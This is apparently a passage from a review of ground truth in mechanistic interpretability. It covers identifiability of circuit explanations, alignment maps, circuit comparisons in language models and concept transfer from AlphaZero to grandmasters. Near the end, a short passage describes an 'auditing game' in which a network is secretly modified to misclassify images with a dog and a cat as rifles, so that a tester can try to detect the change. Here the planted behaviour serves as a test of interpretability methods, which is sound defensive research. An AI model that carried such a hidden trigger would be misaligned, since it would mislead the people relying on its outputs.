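The label scores are less impressive than they look. The benchmark has 43 attention components and 120 MLPs, and the aggregators and routers also total 43, which suggests that those labels belong to the attention components. If so, labelling every attention component an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would get 104 of 163 right, or 64 per cent, only slightly below Qwen's 67 per cent.

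The task score is also weak evidence about the mechanism, because an agent that sees a list of numbers and their squares can describe the task without examining the network. The score for describing individual components is the most relevant measure, and the best average was 0.59. Even here, an agent can gain credit by inferring a component's role from the network's behaviour. The circuits have 1.94 components on average, and in a circuit with one component, that component's role is nearly the same as the task.

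The language-model judges' scores seem reasonably reliable. Two people independently rated 68 component descriptions, and their ratings agreed substantially with the judges' (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Failures more often came later, from incomplete tests, code errors or proposals that the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but had the most trouble running its code.

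Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model. HyVE described eight of the ten components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six correctly and three partly correctly with GPT-5.4. The reference was an analysis published by other researchers, which the agent might have seen in training and which could be wrong where the two disagreed.

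## Whether a network has one true mechanism

HyVE's description of the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B differed from the published one. Either could be wrong, but both could also be right. A task has one correct answer for each input, but several different descriptions of a network may pass every test researchers use to accept one. An answer key that accepts only one of these descriptions would be arbitrary.

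Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense. They call two explanations incompatible if both meet the same standards for explaining the same behaviour but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

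### Listing every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched this network for explanations in two ways, matching the two usual orders of work in interpretability.

The circuit-first search tests every subnetwork by deleting the rest of the network, and keeps the subnetworks that make no errors. It then interprets each remaining unit as a logic gate by picking a cut-off, counting activations above it as true, and checking that the resulting gate fits the units that feed into it. The algorithm-first search starts from formulas for exclusive-or and looks for units that match each formula's intermediate steps with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy.

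Neither search found a unique explanation, and uniqueness failed at all four points where it could:

- **Several circuits.** In the main example, 85 subnetworks computed exclusive-or perfectly.
- **Several interpretations of one circuit.** Each of these circuits had 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.
- **Several algorithms for one network.** The researchers tried two formulas on this network, and both aligned perfectly.
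- **Several places for one algorithm.** The two formulas had 159 perfect alignments between them, not counting alignments contained in others.

For a second network of the same size, they tested all 56 formulas that their rules allowed. Four aligned perfectly, in twelve ways altogether. The circuit-first search found 59 circuits in this network, with 114,230 interpretations.

The numbers grew quickly with network size, from a median of 38 interpretations and 8 alignments with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 interpretations and 3,700 alignments with five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the numbers, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

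### Where the extra explanations come from

These totals overstate how many different mechanisms the networks could have. Of the four formulas that aligned with the second network, one is "at least one input is on, and not both", which also correctly describes network 1 in the first section. Another is "not (both or neither)". These two formulas align with the same units and differ only in which values count as true and which as false. The other two repeat this pair with a redundant check that at least one input is on.

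Many of the interpretations differ just as little. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 for one circuit. A unit in the circuit's first layer counts as "not both" with a cut-off of −0.003 and as "neither" with a cut-off of 0.321, so its activation must be highest when no input is on, lower for one and lowest for two. The other unit in that layer behaves the same way. In half of the 24 interpretations, the first unit is labeled "not both" and the other "neither", and in the rest the labels are reversed. One three-valued variable, the number of active inputs, would cover both halves, but the search allowed only two-valued variables.

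Other interpretations differ only in states that ordinary inputs never produce. Let P be true unless exactly one input is on, and let Q be true unless both are on. One interpretation of the circuit's last step is "not P" and another is "Q and not P". They disagree only when P and Q are both false, which no input can produce. A swap can make both false by taking P from a run with one input on and Q from a run with both on. The circuit-first search accepts both interpretations because it never intervenes.

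The surplus of circuits has a different cause. Suppose a network contains networks 1 and 2 side by side, outputs the average of their results, and counts anything above 0.25 as on. Deleting either half leaves outputs of 0 or ½, so each half is a perfect circuit with its own algorithm. The network still has a definite mechanism, because a complete description would include both halves. Swaps show that neither half is the whole mechanism. If the input is (1, 0) but the hidden units of network 1 are given their values from a run on (0, 0), network 2 still contributes ½ and the output stays on.

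Some of the ambiguity is harder to remove. In the second network, either of two units in the first layer could represent "at least one input is on", and both choices passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues scored swaps of one variable at a time, so joint swaps might have ruled out one of the units. The network may instead store the quantity twice. An answer key that listed only one of these units would wrongly penalise a method that found the other.

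### An alignment for every algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched variables with whole units, the simplest kind of alignment map. Distributed alignment search also allows rotations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows a much wider range of maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider maps that apply any reversible function to a layer's activations. The researcher translates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs, and translates back.

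They prove that with such maps, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer retains all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
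4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from runs on actual inputs, the kind researchers use in practice. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They show, for example, that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet the second assumption if rounding is ignored.

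In a small example of the proof, a layer in front of network 2 only copies the two bits, so h1 = x and h2 = y, and network 2 then compares h1 and h2. A false hypothesis is that this layer computes V, "at least one input is on", and the network later outputs "V and not both".

No rotation makes the hypothesis fit network 2. The hypothesis predicts that moving V from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) turns the output on, and that the reverse move leaves it off. But whichever rotated coordinate the researcher swaps, h1 and h2 end up equally far apart in both cases. Network 2's output depends only on that distance, so both swaps give the same output.

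An unrestricted map can fit the hypothesis by translating each pair (h1, h2) into V and a second coordinate R, which records everything else about the input.

| When it occurs | V | R | Activations (h1, h2) | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | off |
| Input (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | on |
| Input (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (0, 1) | on |
| Input (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | (1, 1) | off |
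| Only after a swap | 1 | 0 | (5, 0) | on |
| Only after a swap | 0 | 1 | (5, 5) | off |
| Only after a swap | 0 | 2 | (6, 6) | off |
| Only after a swap | 0 | 3 | (7, 7) | off |

The last four rows are combinations that swapping V creates but no input produces, so the map can send them to any unused activations. It sends each one to activations for which network 2 happens to give the answer that the hypothesis predicts. As a result, all sixteen swaps agree with the hypothesis, even though the layer only copies its input.

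The general proof builds such a map layer by layer. Because each layer's activations still identify the input, the map can compute any variable of the algorithm from them and give it its own coordinate. The spare coordinates preserve the information that later steps use. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist for every combination a swap can create.

The map therefore has to contain both the algorithm and a detailed record of how the rest of the network responds. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited examples.

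### Maps that learn the task themselves

Their experiments show that gradient descent can often learn such a map. They compared identity maps, which use the network's own units; linear maps, which correspond to rotations; and non-linear maps, for which they used a reversible neural network.

The first task is to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, with the objects equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A three-layer network solved it with over 99 per cent accuracy. One candidate algorithm tests each pair for equality and then compares the results. Identity maps generally gave the worst alignment between this algorithm and the network. With linear maps, alignment accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stores the two results separately there. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared and alignment was almost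 perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached more than 80 per cent alignment accuracy on a network with random weights.

Alignment failed for an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects. The result stayed at about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since further tests suggested that the activations do contain the object's identity.

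The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave to B") or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for all of them before training, when their weights were random, and fell after training for the two smallest. The theorem assumes that the model answers correctly, so it doesn't cover the alignments found in models that fail the task.

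An untrained model can't be carrying out the algorithm in any useful sense. But its activations still contain the names and their order, and the map learned to do the task from these when the researchers trained it to produce the algorithm's answers after each swap.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers aligned almost perfectly at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the map needed for alignment may therefore be more informative about the network than the best score any map can reach.

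### Comparing circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the task, a model receives a sequence of random words, followed later by the beginning of the same sequence, and has to predict the next word. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a control mixture. They ran the ACDC method three times for each model in each condition, which produced 75 circuits.

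In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits for rare and common words came from rerunning the method on a new sample. Two circuits from different frequency bands had on average 37 per cent of their connections in common (the shared connections divided by all those in either circuit), and two from the same band had only 38 per cent.

The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections that appeared in only one condition to the core that all conditions share. Depending on the model, this improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on the connections' own band. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of a circuit's performance. Swapping activations between bands supported the same conclusion. The researchers call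 the apparent difference "phantom specialization" and suggest that ACDC draws one sample from a large set of interchangeable circuits.

Transfer was not always symmetrical. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on more common ones, but circuits for common words were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rare words, which include most of the connections in the others. They did not look for specialisation inside components, and their tests could have missed advantages of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. To check that their method can detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The method correctly found two mechanisms in six of these.

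The way researchers compare circuits can also create an apparent similarity. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one trained with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. The overlap between the ten most important attention heads in each was 0.666 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the networks and the extracted circuits were unchanged.

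Some of their findings were more robust. In the sparse network, they deleted the components found only in circuits for multi-rule proofs. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task, while accuracy on the corresponding single-rule proofs stayed above 99 per cent. This result comes from an intervention with a predicted effect, so it doesn't depend on how anyone ranks or counts heads.

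A single circuit may also combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with a task about which object is in which box. They measured how much of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each circuit preserved, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a circuit with everything removed scores 0. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. A circuit of the same size from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of this circuit's connections, 70 per cent belonged to only one of the two single-task circuits, even though it looked like one faithful mechanism for both tasks.

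The same thing can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter, then tested whether the circuit for each variant worked on the other variants.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
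| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model may use a different procedure for late positions, or the same procedure with additional components.

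These results are consistent with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Both groups found that circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transfer well, and the failures occurred on other tasks. Structural overlap was a poor predictor of transfer in both studies. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. Whether a model has one mechanism for a task therefore depends partly on how broadly researchers define the task.

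### Narrowing the choice

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear alignment maps. This rules out the map in the table above, and it fits the observation that linear alignment in the 410-million-parameter model improved as the model learned its task. Sutter and colleagues also find the restriction intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map can supply part of the answer. The restriction would also reject a correct algorithm if the network encodes a variable non-linearly. And it can't guarantee a unique explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations with even simpler maps.

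Requiring the map to work on new inputs is a less arbitrary restriction, but the result depends on how those inputs differ from the training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps for untrained models worked on held-out sentences containing names the maps had been trained on, but accuracy was low when the test names were new. Running the same search on a network with random weights also helps, because if a type of map succeeds there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence about what training produced.

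Méloux and colleagues favour judging explanations by several criteria at once. They cite a framework modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation must hold at several levels and survive attempts to refute it. They also want researchers to justify leaving components out, which is what strict interchange intervention training tests. Extra tests would remove many of the explanations they counted. Swaps can separate "not P" from "Q and not P", and can show that half of a double network isn't all of it. But no test can separate "at least one and not both" from "not (both or neither)", because their predictions are the same for every intervention.

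Preferring the shortest explanation would rule out the two formulas that contain a redundant check. This rule is less reliable for circuits, because the shortest correct circuit in the double network omits half of what the network does. Méloux and colleagues add that a single extra component is a poor reason to dismiss an otherwise different explanation, and report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. Length also depends on the vocabulary used to write the explanation. "The number of active inputs is one" is shorter than any of their formulas, but it can't be written in their language of logic gates. Simplicity may be more useful for judging an algorithm and its alignment map together. The map in the table needs a separate entry for every combination that a swap creates, so it is no shorter than a list of the results it is supposed to explain.

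The most promising reply is to accept that several answers can be correct and to score methods up to an equivalence, but the equivalence is difficult to choose. If all networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, the standard reduces to task-level ground truth. If equivalent networks must have the same connections, Bayat Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits count as different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva's congruity score compares activations up to a linear transformation, and the dispute over clocks and pizzas was largely about which equivalence to use. A workable rule is to name a set of interventions and treat two descriptions as equivalent if they predict the same result for every intervention in the set. The set can be larger or smaller depending on what the explanation is for.

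This is close to the pragmatic position that Méloux and colleagues discuss, in which an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Defenders of distributed alignment search argued similarly when critics objected that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways. But a researcher who wants to know how the network normally works, not just how to steer it, has to include interventions that would expose such pathways.

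Méloux and colleagues also doubt that uniqueness is always achievable. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. A pendulum's motion is still definite even though both formulations describe it. Likewise, a network's weights determine the outcome of every possible intervention, but the evidence leaves open which of several descriptions of those outcomes to use.

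### What compiling a network settles

The compiler's record for a Tracr network correctly describes the network, as anyone can confirm from the weights. It also rules out some rival descriptions, such as any that gives a role to an idle component.

Other competing descriptions are as correct as the recorded one. The program `frac_prevs` marks each "x" and averages the marks, but the network could also be described as marking every token that is *not* "x", averaging those marks and subtracting the result from one. This description uses the same coordinates with the labels reversed, and it correctly predicts the result of every swap. A description in which a single step computes the fraction is also true, but less informative.

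A rival description that is harder to rule out is that the network counts the "x" tokens and then divides by the number of tokens so far. No component stores the count, but at any one position the count and the fraction contain the same information, so swaps between runs at the same position can't refute this description. A swap between positions can refute it. For example, after "xa" the count is 1 and the stored fraction is ½. If a researcher copies that ½ to the fourth token, the description predicts an output of ¼, but the network outputs ½. A researcher could still defend the description by using an alignment map that multiplies the stored value by the number of tokens up to its current position, so that the copied ½ stands for a count of 2, but the map would then undo a division that the network had already performed.

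A sufficiently complex alignment map could probably match even a network compiled with Tracr to programs that nobody wrote. Tracr keeps the input tokens in the residual stream through every layer, and Sutter and colleagues' construction relies on that information. The advantage of the compiler's record is that it fixes an alignment map before anyone runs an intervention, so nobody can have adjusted that map to fit the results.

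## Which ground truth each kind of knowledge claim needs

A compiler's record of a network's internal steps is stricter ground truth than many claims about the network need. Anyone who knows the rules of Othello can check the claim that Othello-GPT makes legal moves. But checking the claim that it finds those moves only by adding up many local rules would require a record of its internal steps, which nobody has. A claim about the world that someone has extracted from a network needs a third kind of ground truth.

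### Five claims and their answer keys

To test the claim that a network computes a particular function, researchers need only the correct outputs. For addition modulo 113, a table of all 12,769 answers is enough to settle it. Most tasks have too many inputs for a full table, so researchers test a sample, and the result applies only to similar inputs. Correct outputs don't identify the mechanism, as the clock and pizza networks showed. A single wrong answer refutes the claim as stated, but the network may still contain a mechanism for the task. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that linguists often attribute people's grammatical errors to limits on memory or attention. They suggest that a language model's errors, too, may not always show that it lacks the underlying ability.

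To claim that a probe can read a quantity from the activations, a researcher needs the quantity's true value for every test input. Task-level ground truth supplies these values if the quantity belongs to the task. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

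A probe's success shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Probes can also recover information from untrained networks, so Li and colleagues needed to know how well their Othello probes worked on one. If a probe fails, the result applies only to that type of probe and those labels. For example, Li and colleagues' linear probe failed on piece colour, although another linear probe could decode piece ownership.

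Showing that the network uses the quantity requires an intervention. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) adopt a similar standard for representation in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They hold that an internal feature represents X only if it has a causal role in the model's behaviour concerning X and the model exploits it in a way that explains its success. The ground truth for an intervention is the output that should follow when the quantity changes, which can often be determined from the task alone. In Othello, the rules determine which moves are legal on an edited board, so Li and colleagues could test whether the network used the board state without knowing its algorithm.

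Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. Its strongest activations occur only for that bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its own physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can control the output, but weaker evidence about how the model normally answers questions about the bridge, because the feature never takes such a value in ordinary use. Replacing the feature's value with values it takes on other inputs would test that more directly.

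An intervention that leaves the output unchanged can also mislead. The researcher may have edited the quantity in a layer after the one where the network uses it, or edited an unused copy, such as `tokens:x` in the compiled network. A second copy may also have kept the output the same.

The claim "It computes by this algorithm and nothing else matters" has a positive part, about the algorithm's steps, and a negative part, about everything outside them. Testing it requires a ground truth that lists the variables, the alignment map, the steps and the idle components. Compiled networks have this ground truth, and networks trained to follow a program have an approximate version. The negative part is hard to establish in ordinary models. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models run simple heuristics alongside more principled circuits, so a correct account of a circuit can omit a heuristic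 that determines the answer on other inputs.

Finally, someone may claim that what they extracted from a network is true of the world. The ground truth for this claim is whatever produced the data, such as the rules of a game or a physical process. Suppose someone uses an interpretability method to extract from Othello-GPT the rule that, after a move at A4, discs on B4 and C4 belong to the player who just moved. The rule roughly describes something the network does, but it is false of Othello because it has exceptions. Someone who knew only that the rule was false of Othello couldn't tell whether the method had produced an incorrect description of the network or the network had learned an unreliable rule.

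| Claim | Answer key | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network computes this function | Correct outputs | The behaviour is right on the tested inputs | The network departs from the function on some input | Modular addition: clock and pizza networks both pass |
| A probe can read this quantity | The quantity's value for each input | The information is present | This type of probe didn't find it with these labels | Othello: ownership passes and colour fails with a linear probe |
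| The network uses the quantity | The output that should follow when the quantity changes | The output depends on the edited activations in the predicted way | The network doesn't use it, or the edit missed the place or layer where it does | Othello: edits to the stored board change the predicted moves |
| It computes by this algorithm and nothing else matters | Variables, alignment map, steps and idle components | The description, or an equivalent one, fits every tested intervention | The algorithm, the alignment map or the key is wrong | Compiled transformers and networks trained to follow a program |
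| The extracted claim is true of the world | The source of the data | The claim holds in the tested cases, however the method arrived at it | The method misread the network, or the network is wrong | Chess concepts from AlphaZero |

### The argument that the task is enough

Olah's comparison of networks to telescopes suggests that microscope AI might not need mechanism-level ground truth. Its users want to learn about the world through regularities and hidden quantities in the training data, and they can check claims about either against the data's source. A testbed would then need to record only the function and the quantities behind it, not the network's algorithm.

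Othello supports this argument. Using only Othello-GPT's activations, Li and colleagues' non-linear colour probe correctly identified the state of about 98 per cent of squares, even though the network probably stores ownership rather than colour and the probe did part of the calculation itself. An account of a network can therefore be wrong about the encoding and still yield true statements about the game, just as the accurate account of the A4 rule yields a false one.

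However, microscope AI needs more than knowledge of the world. Evan Hubinger, who wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* under the name evhub, later added the safety condition that developers should use interpretability tools to confirm that the model only predicts and doesn't optimise (search for whatever best meets some objective). Knowing the correct predictions can't confirm this, because it is a claim that the model lacks a certain mechanism. Hubinger also questions whether prediction and optimisation can be separated cleanly. A model that can say what the best action would be for someone in a given situation probably has to run some kind of search to find it.

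Beckmann and Queloz argue that to compress its data efficiently, a model needs internal variables that correlate with the hidden variables of the process that generated the data. These needn't be variables that anyone would list when defining the task. For example, the rules of chess determine every legal move and the result of every finished game, but they don't include concepts such as control of space or long-term sacrifice. Such intermediate concepts may be what someone hopes to learn from the network, and a testbed's answer key can't include the ones nobody has discovered. A testbed can still measure whether a concept helps someone perform the task, though this tests whether the concept is useful rather than whether it is the right one.

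Some regularities inside a network also have nothing to do with the world. In the essay quoted in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah writes that a scratch on a telescope's lens is highly visible, and that a poor telescope's flaws stand out when one can compare it with a better telescope. Networks trained on the same data can be compared in the same way. The addition networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different starting weights used different key frequencies, so a frequency of 14 is a fact about one network rather than about addition. The circles recurred in all of them and are a better candidate for knowledge about the task, although recurrence can also come from a shared architecture.

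The remaining step in the argument, checking a claim against the data's source, works best when someone can test the source on new cases. For example, suppose a lamp has two controls. In every recorded case, each control is at 0 or 1, and the lamp is lit when exactly one of them is at 1. Accurate readings of the two exclusive-or networks from the first section both fit these records, but with both controls at ½, network 1 predicts that the lamp will be lit and network 2 predicts that it will be dark. Someone with access to the lamp can try this setting to see which prediction is right.

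Someone with only the records can't choose between the two readings, and mechanism-level ground truth would not help. It would confirm that one network adds and the other compares, but the lamp could work either way. The readings do show which experiment to run, because they show where two good models of the same data differ.

The argument therefore holds when people can test an extracted claim at its source, under the conditions in which they intend to rely on it. It does not support the safety condition, and it is of little use when people cannot access the source.

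### The argument for known mechanisms

The opposite argument starts from the cases where a microscope would be most valuable, those where nobody knows the answer. Users cannot check the extracted claim in these cases, so they have to rely on the method's record elsewhere. A record based only on tasks with known answers is open to the objection about the colour probe, which gives correct boards because it can do some of the computation itself, using labels that people already had. Nobody could have trained it on a question without labels. Supporters of this argument would therefore insist on testbeds where the experimenter knows the mechanism and can confirm that a method reads it correctly.

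Someone who does not know an answer in advance may still be able to check it later, as with a mathematical proof or a plan in chess, and part of this argument does not account for this. The argument is strongest for claims that are slow, expensive or dangerous to test, and for claims that something is absent.

To learn about the world from a network, a user needs a method that reads the network correctly and a network that is right about the world. A good record of reading mechanisms is evidence only of the first. If a method reads correctly 90 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of what it could extract is true, then 72 per cent of its readings will be correct readings of true content, assuming the two are independent. Some misreadings may also happen to be true. Mechanism-level testbeds can estimate the 90 per cent figure. Estimating the 80 per cent figure requires task-level ground truth,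 meaning new cases with known outcomes on which to test the network's predictions.

A method's error rate on an artificial testbed may not carry over to a language model. The method might succeed on compiled networks only because Tracr keeps their variables separate. Networks trained to follow a program are more realistic, but they are tiny.

Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by testing a method on the same program in increasingly realistic forms: compiled, rotated, compressed and trained. A score that stays high throughout is better evidence than a high score on the compiled network alone. If the score falls, as it did when *InterpBench* compared a compiled network with a trained one, the compiled-network result may not carry over to more realistic networks. Even the most realistic networks in this series are small and perform only one task each.

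Another approach is to start with a realistic network and plant a small, known change in it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher modifies a trained network, for example so that it classifies images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher then has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The network can be as large and disordered as any other. But the ground truth covers only the modification, so the game can test whether a method finds that change but can't check anything else the method reports.

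Both approaches test methods on planted programs or modifications that people thought of. A method's record on these is therefore least informative about concepts that people don't have, which are the ones a microscope's user most wants to find. Olah expects networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks approach human ability, and then to stay clear but become increasingly alien.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

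AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so it may well have learned something about the game that people haven't. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for such concepts and used human learning as the test.

It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line from the same search. They then looked for a vector v that satisfies

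v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t,

where z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations at step t of the better and the worse line. The vector stands for something that the better line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. Adding comparisons with several worse lines narrowed the choice further.

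This procedure requires no labels, and it has no answer key. In place of a key, Schut and colleagues used three filters:

- **Difficulty.** They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap in playing strength, the stronger version would expect to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one.
- **Teachability.** They found positions that exemplify each concept, and an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
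- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions of AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 18 in every 1,000 concepts would survive the last two filters. Such a low yield was acceptable because a computer applied both filters. If each had required a laboratory experiment, a method that failed so often would have had little practical use, even though it eventually found something.

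The novelty filter is also only a proxy, because a concept can be missing from a sample of grandmasters' games and still be familiar to grandmasters. Activations on AlphaZero's games do span more independent directions than activations on human games in the layers the researchers chose (8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other).

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles for three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the two solving phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

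| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the usual calculation across the 13 concepts gives at least 0.3 with these rises and falls. With an error of 0.3, the gain would still be noticeable but much less certain than the paper's figure implies.

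The results show most directly that the players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its choices, because the researchers counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Agreement with a much stronger player is good evidence of better chess, but it isn't the same as winning more often, and a move marked wrong may have been just as strong. Games played from the test positions would check more directly whether the players had improved.

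It is less clear that the players learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may only have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they consider this less likely with such experienced players. The study compared the student network's training with training on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Showing some players AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped distinguish learning from priming. With only four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance differences in difficulty could also have affected the results. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

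Nobody had to put the concepts into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. A second puzzle for the same concept contains an unusual pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The researchers concede that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

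The vectors mainly served to select good examples, from which the players learned. A mistaken interpretation of a vector would have done no harm, because the players never relied on one. The study is therefore a good example of extracting knowledge with only task-level checks. It does not show whether AlphaZero itself uses the vectors, and showing that would require an intervention. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes an intervention that amplifies a concept in the network. Neither the intervention nor the study with the players identifies the algorithm AlphaZero uses to choose its moves.

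### Designing a testbed

An experimenter should state the level of the claim before running the method, and define the ground truth for that level. For example, the neural decompiler for Tracr networks scored much higher on recovering the function than on recovering the exact program, so someone who chooses between the scores afterwards can make the same result look like a success or a failure. Stating the level first also keeps experimenters from crediting a method with finding an algorithm when it has only found a component, or with showing that a network uses information when it has only shown that the information is present.

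A testbed for algorithms should also include several mechanisms for one task. With four equally common mechanisms, a method that always outputs "clock" would be right only a quarter of the time. Sun and Toneva's six programs for recognising permutations are a good start. Varying the encoding separately would show whether a method responds to the algorithm's steps or only to the encoding.

Scoring should accept equivalent encodings, so a correct report of "mine on E3" shouldn't be penalised because the answer key for Othello lists "black on E3". Experimenters can judge equivalence by a set of interventions chosen in advance, as the previous section suggested. They can also repeat the search on a network with random weights to guard against overly flexible alignment maps.

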